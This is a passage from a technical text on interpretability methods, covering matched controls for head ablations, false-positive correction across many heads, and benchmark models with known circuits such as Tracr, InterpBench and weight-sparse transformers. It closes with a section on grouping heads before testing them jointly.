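Ablating several heads can damage a model regardless of what those heads do, so a control should remove the same number of heads from the same layers. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) ablates the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and, separately, an equal number of random heads from that layer. It zeroes the selected heads' outputs but leaves their attention patterns unchanged. The control heads' outputs should also be similar in size to those of the heads being tested, since removing a large vector can disrupt later layers even if it carries no relevant information.

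If suppressing a feature changes the answer, a change of the same length in another direction should have less effect. A random direction is a weak control because it may overlap too little with the directions that later components read to have any effect. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, its cosine similarity with any particular one of those directions is typically only about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$. A better control is a change of the same length along another trained feature that is active on the same prompt but has an unrelated meaning.

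Testing many heads produces false positives. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads mattered, about seven would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. Selecting the best-looking heads and measuring them again on the same prompts would also exaggerate their effects. Han-yu Wang corrected for the number of heads, assigned roles to heads using one set of prompts, and ablated the groups of heads on 500 new prompts in each of six settings. The roles correctly predicted the direction of each group's average effect in every setting.

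Ahmad and colleagues fixed their list of units before running any doses, and they fitted and froze the lines before measuring the intermediate doses. This prevents a researcher from choosing a rule that happens to suit the results. The choice of core neurons was less strict because the team had noticed them in ordinary runs before building the list, although a search that used only the weights found the same neurons.

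### Models with known mechanisms

To test whether a method finds the true mechanism, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know, because controls can only show that a result is unlikely to be an accident. Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know where each step happens. These weights don't resemble those of a trained model, so it's hard to know whether a method that works on them will also work on trained models.

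*InterpBench* (2024) contains 85 transformers trained so that their parts behave like those of a Tracr program, and one trained on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Every model reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on validation data. Every model also scored 100% on a stricter test, in which swapping parts that have no role in the program must leave the output unchanged. The stricter test matters because a trained network could implement the program and also develop a second route to the output elsewhere.

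Compiled models are much too easy a test in one respect, because they produce few interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction in 99 of the 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can therefore produce an interaction only if a later operation combines its output with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts. Even in the other 30 programs, the interaction was zero for nearly half of the patches that changed the output.

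In those 99 programs, noising and denoising give the same score for every component, so a method that misses sufficient routes or backup heads could still score perfectly. Testing for that failure requires models with redundancy built in, such as two copies of the same operation joined by an OR. The count of 99 covers only the compiled programs, so the trained InterpBench models may have more interactions.

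OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers come closer to ordinary language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. Their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. The circuits could do the tasks alone, and deleting only the circuits severely impaired performance, which is good evidence that the rest of the model could not do the tasks unaided.

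The researchers still had to discover the mechanisms, because they didn't write these circuits in advance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have explanations that can be checked one weight at a time, which was not true of dense models. But a model with few connections has less room for parallel routes. In the 2025 work, researchers trained "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. A researcher could use them to test whether an intervention suggested by the sparse circuit has the predicted effect in the dense model.

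### Grouping heads before joint tests

In models without a known answer, the main obstacle to testing heads jointly is the number of combinations. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs. Testing each pair on 1,000 prompts takes more than 10 million patched runs, and a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 515 spurious interactions. The same heads form 487,344 groups of three. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads, which form about 13.1 million pairs.

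Grouping the heads first keeps the number of pairs manageable. The seven groups in the IOI circuit and the remaining 118 heads make eight sets, which form only 28 pairs. However, the groups must not mix heads with opposite effects. In Pythia-410M, Han-yu Wang's writers and cancellers would have appeared irrelevant if they had been grouped together.

Sorting heads by the sign of their individual effects before grouping them prevents most of the cancellation between opposing effects. Heads that are each sufficient on their own need to be tested by denoising instead. Heads that carry the same feature between the same two positions are good candidates for grouping.
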